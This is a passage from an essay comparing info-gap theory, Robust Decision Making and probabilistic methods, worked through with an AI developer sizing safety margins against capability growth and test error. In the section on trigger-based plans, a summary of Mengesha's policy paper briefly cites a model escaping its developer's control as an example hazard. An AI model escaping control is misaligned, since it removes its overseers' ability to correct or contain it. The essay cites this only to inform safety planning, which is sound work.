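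Sniedovich asks why the investor should prefer the answer from one estimate over the other if both are poor. He also observes that the radius has nearly doubled. It grew because the second estimate is more optimistic. Every split pays exactly 10 when both securities pay 10, so no split can have a radius larger than the distance from the estimate to the point (10, 10), and (20, 20) is further from that point than (16, 14) is.

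For these two estimates the choice of split hardly matters. An investor who starts from (16, 14) but divides the money equally gets a radius of 7.07 instead of 7.21. Sniedovich gives stronger evidence by varying the estimate while keeping the sum of the two payments at 30. At (10, 20) the most robust decision is to put everything into the second security, and at (20, 10) it is to put everything into the first. Putting everything into the second security gives a radius of 10 at (10, 20) but zero at (20, 10).

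### Two plans for an AI developer

An AI developer can face the same problem when it is unsure of two quantities at once. Let x be the number of doublings by which the model's true level lies above the measured one, and let g be its growth in doublings a month. The developer is choosing between two plans:

- **Plan A** has a safety margin of three doublings and a review after six months. The safeguards last until the review if x + 6g ≤ 3.
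- **Plan B** has a margin of two doublings and a review after three months. The safeguards last if x + 3g ≤ 2.

Plan A costs more in safeguards and plan B costs more in testing. Assume the developer can act on the review at once under either plan.

The developer's best guess is that the measurement is right, so x is 0, and that growth is g′. To apply info-gap theory it must also decide how to compare errors in the two quantities, which have different units. It does this with two scales, s and w. At a horizon of uncertainty α, the true x may be anywhere between −αs and αs, and the true g may be anywhere within αw of g′. The worst combination for either plan is x = αs together with g = g′ + αw. Plan A therefore passes as long as

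αs + 6(g′ + αw) ≤ 3,

and solving for the largest α that passes, with the same steps for plan B, gives

radius of A = (3 − 6g′) / (s + 6w)

radius of B = (2 − 3g′) / (s + 3w).

Let s be 1, so that α = 1 allows a test error of one doubling, about the size of METR's error bars. The results for different values of g′ and w are:

| Estimated growth g′ | Scale w | Radius of plan A | Radius of plan B | More robust plan |
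|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (doubling in 4 months) | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 | A |
| 0.342 (doubling in 89 days) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.85 | B |
| 0.25 (doubling in 4 months) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.71 | B |

The top two rows differ only in which published doubling time they use, but the ranking of the plans reverses. When w is 0.05, the plans tie at a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Faisal's figure for the current pace is 3.6 months, so a small revision to it could change the developer's choice.

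In the bottom row the estimate is back at 0.25, but the developer treats growth as much harder to predict. The ranking reverses again, although the facts about the model and the safeguards have not changed. At this estimate, plan B ranks higher whenever w is above 0.083.

The developer could justify setting w at 0.1 by taking half the width of the range of published doubling times, which run from 89 days to about seven months, or from 0.34 to 0.14 doublings a month. Plan B then wins, but only by 0.96 to 0.94, and this result also depends on the shape of the sets. The calculation lets both errors reach their limits together, which makes each set a rectangle. Ben-Haim's investment problem uses ellipses, which exclude the corners where both errors are at their worst. With ellipses and the same scales, plan A wins by 1.29 to 1.20.

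The developer cannot tell from either radius what happens further away. Suppose the test understated the model by half a doubling and growth turns out to be 0.45 doublings a month. Plan A falls short by 0.2 doublings, while plan B has 0.15 to spare. But if the test understated the model by 1.4 doublings and growth is 0.25, plan A has 0.1 to spare and plan B falls short by 0.15. A developer that chose plan A because of the first row would be unprotected if growth were fast. That case would need an α of 4, far outside the sets the developer examined.

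Comparing the two requirements directly is more informative here than calculating the radii. Plan A tolerates a test error of 3 − 6g and plan B tolerates 2 − 3g. These are equal when growth is one third of a doubling a month, or one doubling every three months. Plan A can absorb a larger test error if growth is slower than that, and plan B can if it is faster. The developer still has to judge whether growth is slower or faster than this rate, but it can now put that specific question to its forecasters.

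These plans also confirm Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap and min-max can give different advice. In the first row's case, an info-gap user picks plan A. Suppose a min-max planner takes the worst case to be a test error of two doublings and growth of 0.35, and wants the safeguards to fall short by as little as possible. Plan A would fall short by 1.1 doublings and plan B by 1.05, so this planner picks plan B.

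### When the estimate doesn't affect the ranking

The objection is much weaker when only one quantity is uncertain and more of it is always worse. Suppose the developer trusts its measurement completely, so that x is 0 and only growth is unknown. Plan A then fails above 0.5 doublings a month and plan B above 0.67. Because its limit is higher, plan B has the larger radius under every estimate at which it works. Changing the scale multiplies both radii by the same factor, so plan B's radius stays larger.

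In this case a local analysis gives a global answer. Plan B can withstand every growth rate that plan A can, so it is at least as good across the whole uncertainty space, including the parts that the info-gap user never examined. The comparisons of review dates and capability limits in the previous section were all of this kind, so the developer could rank those options without settling which published growth rate was right.

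The same holds with any number of unknowns if one plan is safe everywhere the other is. For example, a plan with a three-doubling margin and a three-month review is at least as robust as plan A or plan B, whatever the starting estimate. The estimate starts to matter when each plan is safe in some cases where the other fails.

If the developer only needs to rank the plans, and only growth is uncertain, it can compare their breaking points directly, without using the estimate, the nested sets or α. But the ranking doesn't show whether the better plan is good enough, because Plan B's breaking point is 0.67 doublings a month whether growth that fast is a remote possibility or next year's average.

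### Where plausibility comes in

The natural reason to treat a test error of one doubling as equal to a growth error of 0.05 doublings a month, rather than 0.25, is that the developer would find the two errors about equally surprising. That is a judgement about plausibility, which a likelihood-free method is supposed to do without. The value of s in the table came from METR's error bars, which are also statistical.

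Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) raise this problem in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, a review of info-gap studies in ecology. They name four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, users describe errors arbitrarily, and users introduce notions of plausibility ad hoc. The two-plan example shows the first three, and the choice of scale shows why the fourth is hard to avoid.

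Keith Hayes wrote an info-gap paper with Ben-Haim and others in 2007 but later criticized the theory. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and his co-authors on the later work say that plausibility is "incompatible with the theory's core premise", so conclusions that rely on plausibility have no logical foundation.

Ben-Haim himself warned in 1994 that a distance like the radius "has no connotation of likelihood", and that it could be dangerous to judge the likelihood of failure from it. Some users have done so anyway. Sniedovich quotes a 2008 paper by Mark Burgman, an Australian ecologist, and colleagues, who describe info-gap theory as seeking the decisions "most likely to achieve a minimally acceptable (satisfactory) outcome". Another group wrote in 2009 of using it to minimise the chance of unacceptable costs. Whether a larger radius ever means a better chance of success is a separate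 mathematical question, which Ben-Haim has also worked on. The definition of the radius does not establish that it does, so these users needed a further argument.

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists had applied the theory almost entirely to uncertain parameters. They had typically ignored the possibility that the model itself was wrong or that the parameters depended on one another, either of which can be just as severe. An AI developer could easily make the same mistakes. The two-plan example assumes steady exponential growth, so it leaves out any change of pace in month two. Test error and growth may well be connected too. If METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the newest models properly, the test will understate both the latest model's capability and the pace of improvement. The developer should then take the corners of the rectangle seriously and not cut them off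 by using ellipses.

The philosopher Jan Sprenger made a similar criticism from outside ecology in 2011. Sniedovich quotes him in another of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. Sprenger counted info-gap's simplicity as an advantage, but asked what justifies basing the whole robustness analysis on a single model's estimate when that model may be badly biased. He thought the choice of how to measure distance from the estimate was open to a similar challenge.

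A developer could still choose scales openly and give its reasons. It could say that it set w at 0.1 because published growth rates differ by about that much on either side of the middle, and others could then dispute the choice. But the developer would have to admit that it was using some information about which errors are plausible, and report what happens to the ranking when the scales change.

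### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim answered Sniedovich by name in 2012, calling the criticism "tendentious" and saying that it missed the point. He argued that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models. In his view, this does not make info-gap "a 'local' theory of robustness", because a large radius justifies confidence even far from those models.

Ben-Haim calls a result local if the radius is small, while Sniedovich calls it local if the analyst works outward from one point and stops at the first failure, however far away that is. A large radius therefore does not answer Sniedovich's objection. For example, if one plan fails at every value more than 10 units from the estimate, and another fails only at a single value 9 units away, an info-gap user ranks the first plan higher, with a radius of 10, because the analysis of the second stopped at 9.

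The reply is more convincing as a defence of the question, since a developer does want to know how wrong its forecast can be before the safeguards fail. Sniedovich thinks the info-gap calculation answers only a narrower question, how large the safe region around the estimate is. For a single growth rate, where only faster growth does harm, the two questions have the same answer. With two or more unknowns the answers can differ, because the forecast might be very wrong in a harmless direction and only slightly wrong in a harmful one, while the radius of the safe region measures only the distance to the nearest failure.

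Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether a radius is large, which requires something to compare it with. A developer could compare its radius with the errors in past forecasts, or with the growth rates that experts consider possible. Both are sensible comparisons, but they would add the knowledge about the uncertainty space that Sniedovich says is missing. Ben-Haim's defence therefore works only if the analyst knows more than the info-gap model contains.

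### The exchange with Burgman

Burgman defended the theory from the point of view of someone who has to manage land and animals. He co-authored the Sumatran rhino study with Regan and colleagues, and in 2008 he answered an article by Sniedovich in *Decision Point*, a magazine for conservation scientists. Sniedovich replied point by point in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, which quotes Burgman at length.

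Burgman argued that managers eventually have to buy the land for a reserve or pay for a fence. However they made that decision, they then want to know how wrong their estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. He added that no method can guarantee that the truth will lie in the safe area. He also thought Sniedovich's definition of severe uncertainty was too narrow to be useful.

Sniedovich answered that he had taken the definition from Ben-Haim, who allows that the estimate may be a wild guess or substantially wrong. He also argued that an estimate that was poor before the managers bought the land is just as poor afterwards, and that they still know nothing about how their reserve would fare if the true values are far from the estimate. And he pointed out that ecologists, including Burgman in his own papers, had recommended info-gap theory for finding robust decisions under severe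 uncertainty, which is a much bigger claim than saying it helps to check a decision already made.

Sniedovich has the stronger argument about what the published studies claimed, since the rhino paper has "under severe uncertainty" in its title. Burgman's more modest use of the theory is still reasonable, and it is close to how engineers use the radius of stability. A developer that has already committed to a margin of three doublings and a six-month review can benefit from knowing which combinations of test error and growth would make that plan fail. But the size of the radius does not prove that those combinations are unlikely.

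Hayes and colleagues advise ecologists not to turn to info-gap theory by default under severe uncertainty, however that term is defined. In another passage that Sniedovich quotes, they ask future users to explain why they expect the method to give insight in their particular situation. A developer with one uncertain growth rate could easily do this, but one choosing between plans A and B would have to show that the plans' ranking stays the same under other reasonable estimates and scales.

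The argument continued in *Ecological Applications*, where Sniedovich put his case in 2012 and Burgman and Helen Regan then wrote a letter titled "Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications". Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, answered that no such gap existed. He argued that mathematicians had filled any gap decades before Ben-Haim thought of the theory, because its robustness model was a simple maximin model and a reinvention of the radius of stability.

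That answer again addresses originality. Ecologists may lack a tool that mathematicians have had since the 1960s, and someone who brings it to them under a new name still helps them. Whether it is the right tool for their problem depends on the quality of their estimates. Ben-Haim still recommended it for deep uncertainty in his 2019 chapter. In his 2022 review, Sniedovich repeated that a local analysis around a possibly wild guess should not be used under deep uncertainty, and he called for a global analysis instead.

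## The case for covering the whole range of possible capabilities

Sniedovich calls for a global analysis, which tests a decision over the whole uncertainty space, including the parts far from the estimate. Planners of water supplies and climate policy came to a similar view from experience.

Environmental planners used to start from a best guess about the future and study small departures from it, according to *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018). Planners who look 70 to 100 years ahead often can't settle on a best guess, because the climate, technology, the economy and politics may all change. *Robustness Metrics* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which outcomes matter or what will happen to it. By this definition, an AI developer and a regulator face deep uncertainty if they can't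 agree on a forecast, even if each is confident in their own.

Water companies in England and Wales have a problem much like the AI developer's. They estimate future supply and demand and add a safety margin called target headroom, which they calculate from probability distributions. In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) object that a company planning this way prepares for a single projected future and never examines more extreme ones. The researchers would instead test each plan against a wide range of futures and see how often it works.

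### Three rules for comparing plans

A developer usually has no cheap plan that works in every future, so it has to weigh good results in some futures against bad results in others. Suppose it is choosing between safety margins of three, five and seven doublings, and it considers four futures, in which the model's capability before the next test reaches one, two, three or six doublings above today's estimate. The table gives invented losses in millions of dollars, which include the cost of the safeguards and any damage if they prove inadequate.

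| Safety margin | Loss at 1 doubling | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 | Loss at 6 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 | 150 | 70 |
| 5 doublings | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 7 doublings | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Under maximin, the developer picks the plan with the smallest worst loss, which is the seven-doubling margin.

Under minimax regret, a rule that Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, the developer compares each plan with the best it could have done in the same future:

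regret of plan d in future s = loss of d in s − smallest loss any available plan has in s.

In the six-doubling future, the best plan loses 80, so the three-doubling margin has a regret of 70 and the five-doubling margin has a regret of 20. In the other futures, the best plan loses 10, so the seven-doubling margin has a regret of 70 because it spends too much. The developer picks the five-doubling margin because its largest regret is the smallest.

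Under Starr's domain criterion, the developer sets a requirement and counts the share of futures in which each plan meets it. If the requirement is to lose no more than 20 million dollars, the three-doubling margin meets it in three of the four futures and the other plans meet it in none. If the requirement is that the safeguards stay adequate, the seven-doubling margin meets it in all four futures and the other plans meet it in three.

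So the developer could defend any of the three plans. McPhail and colleagues explain why decision rules disagree by splitting each rule into three steps. The analyst converts the results (into regrets or passes and failures, for example), selects which futures will count, and combines the remaining values into one number. A planner using maximin leaves the losses as they are and selects the future with the largest loss. A planner using minimax regret converts the losses into regrets and selects the future with the largest regret. A planner using the domain criterion converts the losses into passes and failures and averages over all the futures.

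Each rule also ignores something a developer might care about. Maximin considers only each margin's worst outcome, so its choice would stay the same even if the two smaller margins cost nothing in the first three futures. Counting the futures in which a margin meets the 20-million requirement ignores the size of any failure, so the three-doubling margin would still pass in three futures out of four if its loss in the last one were 150 billion dollars instead of 150 million.

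Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice between two others. Suppose an insurer offers a contract under which the developer would lose 120 in each of the first three futures but only 20 in the last. The lowest loss available in the last future is now 20, so the largest regrets become 130 for the three-doubling margin, 80 for five doublings, 70 for seven and 110 for the insurance. The developer turns down the insurance but switches from the five-doubling margin to the seven-doubling one. *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) compares several such measures on one case and advises analysts to use more than one measure.

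### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method called Robust Decision Making (RDM), mainly at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts have used it since the 1990s on problems such as greenhouse gas emissions and water supply. Plans A and B from the previous section can show how it works. Plan A has a margin of three doublings and a review after six months, while plan B has a margin of two doublings and a review after three months.

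**Generate many futures.** Analysts build a model that links plans and assumptions to outcomes, then run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They don't treat any run as a prediction. For the AI developer, the model can be the inequality

x + g × t ≤ m,

where x and g are again the test error and the monthly growth, t is the number of months to the review and m is the margin in doublings. Let x be anything from 0 to 4.58 and g anything from 0 to 0.342, which is a doubling every 89 days. Past measurements of AI capability suggest both ranges.

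To test the candidate plans, the analysts can spread their futures evenly over these ranges. Plan A's safeguards then last until the review in 43% of the futures, and plan B's in 32%.

To find the conditions under which each plan fails, analysts in a large study use statistical software to produce a short description of what the failures have in common, a step they call scenario discovery. The two AI plans are simple enough to analyse by hand. Plan A always fails if the test has understated the model's capability by more than three doublings, even if growth stops completely. It never fails if the test error is below 0.95 doublings, even with the fastest growth in the range. For plan B, these limits are 2 and 0.97 doublings. Within these ranges, both plans are therefore more vulnerable to a faulty measurement than to fast growth.

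The developer can use this finding to design a new plan, with a margin of three doublings and a review after three months. Its safeguards would hold under the fastest growth as long as the test error stayed below 1.97 doublings, or just under fourfold. The developer could then pay for a second set of tests, with different kinds of task, to find out whether a larger error is possible. The analysts would run the new plan through the same futures, look for its weak points and revise it again.

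*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes the same cycle for a flood wall. After the first round, the analysts might think of new wall designs, and they might also change the set of futures to bring out the differences that matter to the decision. They stop when they understand the options and the trade-offs between them well. People still have to choose, and they may use one or more of the three rules to help.

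Robust decision making (RDM) takes a lot of work and is most useful when there are many possible plans and the system is too complicated to reason about without simulations. It isn't necessary for a problem with two plans and two unknowns, but it might be for a fuller model of AI risk that included attackers who learn, safeguards that become less effective over time, and competitors that release similar AI models.

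### Plans that change when a trigger is met

RDM often leads analysts to adaptive plans, which set out what to do now, what to watch, and what to change if the observations cross a stated threshold. *Adaptive mitigation strategies* (Marangoni et al., 2021) studies such plans for climate policy. It models governments that adjust emissions cuts to the warming they observe, and measures how much robustness this adds over plans fixed in advance.

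An AI developer could run a short test every month between full tests, and restrict access to the model if the result rose faster than expected. Its safeguards would then have to handle less growth in capabilities, but only if the developer could respond quickly. With monthly tests and a two-month response, the safeguards must still handle up to three months of growth.

A trigger based on the same tasks as the full test would share its errors. If both tests understate the model's capabilities by a factor of ten, the developer could pass every monthly check even though its safeguards are already inadequate. The developer would need other evidence to catch this, such as users getting the model to complete tasks it had failed in testing, or attackers getting past a filter more often.

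Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes applying RDM's reasoning to AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities. These policies already contain triggers, but Mengesha objects that they rely on each company's own technical measures and treat each type of hazard separately. His examples include a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety controls, and a model that escapes its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Mengesha wants some triggers to depend on outside evidence of harm to society.

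He also proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans listing the conditions under which they would act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could also require bonds, which companies would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

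Mengesha describes current policies as strong at "local gating" and weak at "global adaptability". By "local" he means within one company, whereas Sniedovich's complaint is about staying close to a point estimate. Mengesha's registry is mainly for coordinating the response after prevention has failed, and a developer could not use it to decide how wide to make its margin. He admits that triggers are hard to set. False alarms make triggers less credible and create pressure to relax them, while triggers that are too lenient let harm build up unnoticed.

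### What full cover would cost an AI developer

If the developer wants its safeguards to last in every future within the ranges above, it must plan for the largest test error and the fastest growth together:

margin needed = 4.58 + 0.342 × t doublings.

| Time between reviews | Test error to absorb | Growth to absorb | Margin needed | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.58 | 4.10 | 8.7 doublings | 411 |
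| 6 months | 4.58 | 2.05 | 6.6 doublings | 99 |
| 3 months | 4.58 | 1.03 | 5.6 doublings | 49 |
| 1 month | 4.58 | 0.34 | 4.9 doublings | 30 |
| Continuous testing | 4.58 | 0 | 4.6 doublings | 24 |

For a model with a measured time horizon of 40 hours and a six-month review, the safeguards would have to stay adequate up to almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. That is 99 times the measured value. The safeguards in the opening example were adequate up to 320 hours, an eightfold margin. If the developer couldn't improve them, it could get a 99-fold margin only by limiting itself to models that measured about 3.2 hours or less.

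More frequent testing helps at first. Reviewing every three months instead of every six removes one doubling of capability between reviews, which halves the capability the safeguards must withstand. But even continuous testing would still require a 24-fold margin, because repeating a test reduces the growth between tests without correcting faults in the test.

The developer can therefore compare the value of better tests and more frequent ones. Ruling out one doubling of test error reduces the required margin as much as holding the review 2.9 months earlier. A developer who already tests every month can gain very little by testing more often. But if they could show that the test never understates the model's capabilities by more than a factor of two, a monthly review would need a margin of only 1.34 doublings, or about 2.5-fold.

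These totals cover every combination of test error and growth within the ranges, including those where both are near their worst. They apply to a developer that knows the capability limit exactly and can respond to a bad test immediately. If it is unsure of the limit by a factor of two, it needs another doubling.

### Studies that ran info-gap and a global method on the same problem

A developer choosing a method will want to know whether the choice affects the decision. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied both info-gap theory and RDM to greenhouse gas emissions paths. Their model allowed for a threshold beyond which the climate responds abruptly, and for learning about that threshold over time. They found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations".

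According to Sniedovich's review of a draft, Hall and colleagues compared four strategies using an uncertain parameter that could take only 2,662 values. A computer could easily check all 10,648 results, so Sniedovich couldn't see why anyone would do a local analysis instead of a global one. This is a fair criticism of the info-gap half of the study. Similarly, an AI developer with two or three unknowns can calculate where its safeguards fail across the whole range almost as easily as it can calculate a radius.

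The draft also said that both methods inform people about trade-offs and that neither gives a strict ranking. Sniedovich replied by quoting Ben-Haim and others who tell info-gap users to choose the most robust option. If Hall and colleagues are right about how people should use the methods, a small difference in recommendations matters less, because neither result is meant to settle the decision.

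The recommendations differed more clearly in water planning. Matrosov and colleagues compared info-gap theory with RDM in a 2013 study of London's water supply, and Roach and colleagues report that the two methods led to different best plans. One possible reason is that info-gap analysts often widen all the uncertainties together, which leaves some combinations untested. An AI developer who widened the ranges for test error and growth together would never consider a large test error with slow growth.

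Roach and colleagues' own study covers part of Sussex, in the south of England. They combined 72 scenarios for river flows with 4 for demand, giving 288 possible futures over 50 years. A plan passed in a future if the risk of a water shortage was no worse than over the previous 50 years. For the global method, they used an algorithm to search for the cheapest plans that passed in a given share of the futures. For info-gap, they generated 28,000 plans at random. For each plan, they started from a middling future and worked outward through neighbouring ones, counting the futures in which the plan passed, until every route outward had reached a future in which it failed.

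The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Plans from the global method often reused treated waste water early on and added smaller sources later, while the info-gap plans more often included a large new reservoir at the start. The researchers attribute this to a blocking effect, in which a plan's failure in one future keeps the analyst from reaching the futures beyond it, including some where the plan would have passed.

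The scoring made part of this result inevitable. Info-gap analysis counts only the passes reached from the starting point, while global analysis counts all passes, so a plan's info-gap score can never be higher than its global score. A planner will therefore usually need a stronger, more expensive plan to get the same score under info-gap. The study shows that global analysis needn't be the more expensive choice, since the global planner was allowed to leave some futures uncovered, but it doesn't show that info-gap wastes money.

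Roach and colleagues also moved the info-gap starting estimate to a milder future and to a more severe one. The recommended plans hardly changed, especially those that passed in most of the futures. The researchers explain that a region large enough to cover most of the range contains all the starting estimates anyway. They warn that the starting estimate might matter more in a more complex case. For AI, this result is most relevant to developers with very wide margins. An eightfold margin covers a small part of a range that takes a 99-fold margin to cover, and the choice between plans A and B did depend on the starting estimate.

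Other comparisons reviewed by McPhail and colleagues suggest that similar rules tend to agree. In one from 2015, two rules based on regret mostly agreed, but choosing between a regret rule and a rule based on meeting a requirement could change the decision. A 2007 study found similar results from maximising expected value, taking precautions and using RDM with a regret measure. McPhail and colleagues then tested their own account of when rankings agree, using three cases: water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on the Rhine. They report that the results supported their account.

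### Caution, and futures that no plan survives

Critics often say that global methods lead to excessive caution. This is a good objection to maximin. In the table of losses, a maximin planner pays 80 million dollars for the largest margin, although 10 million would have been enough in three of the four futures.

The objection is weaker against minimax regret, because that rule also counts the regret of overspending. But the rule doesn't always favour a moderate plan. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies that maximise expected outcomes with policies that avoid regret, and finds that avoiding regret leads to faster emissions cuts, because cutting too little can turn out much worse than cutting too much. Similarly, if a developer believes inadequate safeguards would do far more harm than unnecessary ones, minimax regret will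 probably favour a wide margin, though not necessarily a 99-fold one.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, treat robustness as trading a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. This also answers the objection that robustness is too cautious, since a planner can refuse the trade when it would give up too much expected performance. But calculating expected performance requires probabilities.

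A harder problem arises when every plan fails in the worst future. Plans A and B both fail when the test error is 4.58 doublings and growth is 0.342. If the developer only asks whether the safeguards hold, maximin gives it no reason to prefer either plan. If the developer measures how far the safeguards fall short, the shortfall is 3.63 doublings under plan A and 3.61 under plan B. Maximin then favours plan B because of this small difference, even though the safeguards would be far too weak under both plans.

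Minimax regret handles this better. If all the available plans would do equally badly in some future, they all have zero regret there, so that future doesn't affect the choice. The domain criterion also works, since a future in which every plan fails lowers every plan's score by the same amount. RDM analysts can also treat the failure as a reason to look for a new plan. For example, the developer might add a commitment to withdraw the model if there is evidence of a large test error.

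### Choosing the range and the futures

Planners who want to cover the whole range of possible capabilities have to set an upper limit on growth, so Ben-Haim's complaint that people often can't name a useful worst case applies to them. The limit of 0.342 doublings a month comes from the shortest doubling time used earlier, but growth could be faster, and the plan wouldn't cover it. If the developer raised the limit to 0.5, a six-month review would need a margin of 7.6 doublings, or about 191-fold.

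Defenders of the global approach can reply that others can at least inspect the range. If METR thinks growth of 0.5 is plausible, it can say so, and the developer can recalculate. The result will then change, whereas the robustness radius stays the same when new dangers appear far from the estimate. But this sensitivity also lets a developer improve its score by leaving difficult futures out of the range.

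Planners who count the futures in which a plan passes have to choose how wide a range to cover and which futures to include within it. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem for water planning, where there are many ways to select scenarios. In the AI example, plan A passed in 43% of the futures and plan B in 32% when the analysts spread the test error evenly in doublings. If they instead spread it evenly over the multiple by which the test understates the model's capability, from 1 to 24, the scores fall to 14% and 8%, because most of the futures then have large errors even though the range is the same.

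Plan A ranks higher both times, but a different range can reverse the ranking. If the analysts consider only growth rates from 0.25 to 0.5 doublings a month, and again spread the test error evenly in doublings, plan A passes in 16% of the futures and plan B in 19%. The developer would need a reason to leave out slower growth, and the obvious one is that it thinks slower growth is unlikely.

### Whether counting futures brings likelihood back in

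The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine this worry and another in *Tough enough?* (2022), which discusses robust satisficing as a rule for decisions made with RDM. Robust satisficing means choosing a plan that gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures. One challenge they raise is that the principle may seem plausible only because people are implicitly thinking in probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

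The domain criterion ranks plans by the share of possible futures in which they pass, so it ranks a plan that passes in 90 futures out of 100 above one that passes in 60. That share equals the plan's probability of success if all the futures are equally likely. Someone who claims to have no idea of the probabilities needs another reason to care about the share, because the future that actually happens might be among the 60 and not among the 90.

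If one plan passes in every future where another passes, we can compare the two without knowing the share of futures in which each passes. Plans A and B can't be compared this way, because each passes in some futures where the other fails.

Mogensen and Thorstad also look for support in voting theory. In a simple version, each future counts as one voter, who approves every plan that meets the requirement in that future. This makes good sense if the futures come from people who disagree. A regulator might give equal weight to the forecasts of five independent groups because that is fair to the groups, without claiming that the forecasts are equally likely to be right. It makes less sense when a computer has generated the futures, since the votes don't represent anyone's views, and an analyst can add votes for fast growth by sampling that part of the range more closely.

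They also challenge the "good enough" part of the principle, asking why a planner should settle for acceptable results instead of looking for the best plan by a standard that takes robustness into account. Suppose the requirement is to lose no more than 50 million dollars. In the table of losses, the three-doubling and five-doubling margins both meet it in the same three futures, so a planner who only counts passes has no preference between them. But the smaller margin loses 20 million dollars less in those three futures and 50 million more in the last one, and most developers would want to consider that difference.

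This challenge applies to info-gap theory too, because Ben-Haim also tells people to set a requirement and then make it as robust as possible. A fixed requirement is easier to defend for safeguards, which are either adequate or not, than for their cost. To decide whether to spend the extra 20 million dollars, the developer has to judge how seriously to take the six-doubling future, and it can't get that judgment from the count of futures.

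## The case for using probabilities after all

A developer that counts the futures in which a plan works still has to decide how seriously to take a sudden jump of six doublings. Bayesians, who measure degrees of belief with probabilities, would tell it to assign a probability to that jump and pick the plan with the lowest expected loss.

The earlier table of losses shows how this works. Each margin's loss is the same in the first three futures, so only p, the probability of the six-doubling future, matters. The expected losses in millions of dollars are:

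- **Three doublings:** 10 + 140p
- **Five doublings:** 30 + 70p
- **Seven doublings:** 80

The three-doubling margin has the lowest expected loss if the probability of the big jump, p, is below 29%, the five-doubling margin if p is between 29% and 71%, and the seven-doubling margin if p is above 71%. A developer that picks the smallest margin and refuses to discuss probabilities is acting as if p were below 29%. The maximin planner, who picked the largest, is acting as if p were above 71%, though few people who choose that margin would say they believe this.

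### The complete class theorems

Abraham Wald, who also devised maximin, proved in the 1940s that this pattern is general. Call a plan admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many futures and plans, and the developer may also choose between plans at random. Then every admissible plan has the lowest expected loss under some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the futures. (With infinitely many futures the theorems need further technical conditions, and some admissible plans match only a limit of priors.)

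The theorem can help identify bad choices. In the earlier example, a developer using minimax regret turned down an insurance contract with losses of 120 million in the first three futures and 20 million in the last, then switched from the five-doubling margin to the seven-doubling one. No prior supports that switch, because whatever p is, either the five-doubling margin or the insurance has an expected loss of about 67 million or less, compared with 80 million for the seven-doubling margin. The developer could even toss a coin between the insurance and the five-doubling margin and lose an average of 75 million in the first three futures and 60 million in the last, which is less than 80 million in all four.

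But a developer that decides only once doesn't lose the average amount. If it tosses the coin and the jump never comes, it loses either 30 million or 120 million, and it may reasonably object to risking the larger loss. The theorem assumes that only average losses matter within each future.

The theorem also rules out very little. All three margins were admissible before the insurance was available, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The probability implied by a choice depends on the losses. If the three-doubling margin would lose 1.5 billion dollars in the last future instead of 150 million, choosing it over the five-doubling margin would make sense only if p were below 1.4%. So someone who sees the developer's choice can't work out its probabilities without knowing how bad it thinks a failure would be.

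The strongest form of the Bayesian argument is that a developer's decisions should be consistent with each other. If a developer keeps a narrow margin because it thinks a jump is unlikely, but pays for emergency plans that are worth the money only if a jump is likely, one of those decisions is a mistake, and writing down a probability would make the mistake visible.

### Reading a margin off a distribution

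With a probability distribution, the developer can choose an acceptable chance of failure δ and find the smallest margin m for which

P(x + g × t ≤ m) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x, g and t are again the test error, the monthly growth and the months to the next test. The margin is then a quantile of the distribution. For δ = 1% it is the 99th percentile.

Suppose the next test is in six months. The developer assumes that METR's factor-of-two error bars cover 95% of test errors, so x has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. It expects growth of 1.5 doublings by then, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, their total has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The 99th percentile is 1.5 + 2.33 × 0.71, or 3.1 doublings, which is about a ninefold margin.

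| Assumption | Chance that a three-doubling margin fails | Margin for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7% | 3.1 doublings (9-fold) |
| Test error and growth always move together | 6.7% | 3.8 doublings (14-fold) |
| Standard deviation of growth is 1 instead of 0.5 | 9% | 4.1 doublings (17-fold) |
| A 5% chance that the test understates the model by 4.58 doublings | 6.6% | 6.5 doublings (91-fold) |

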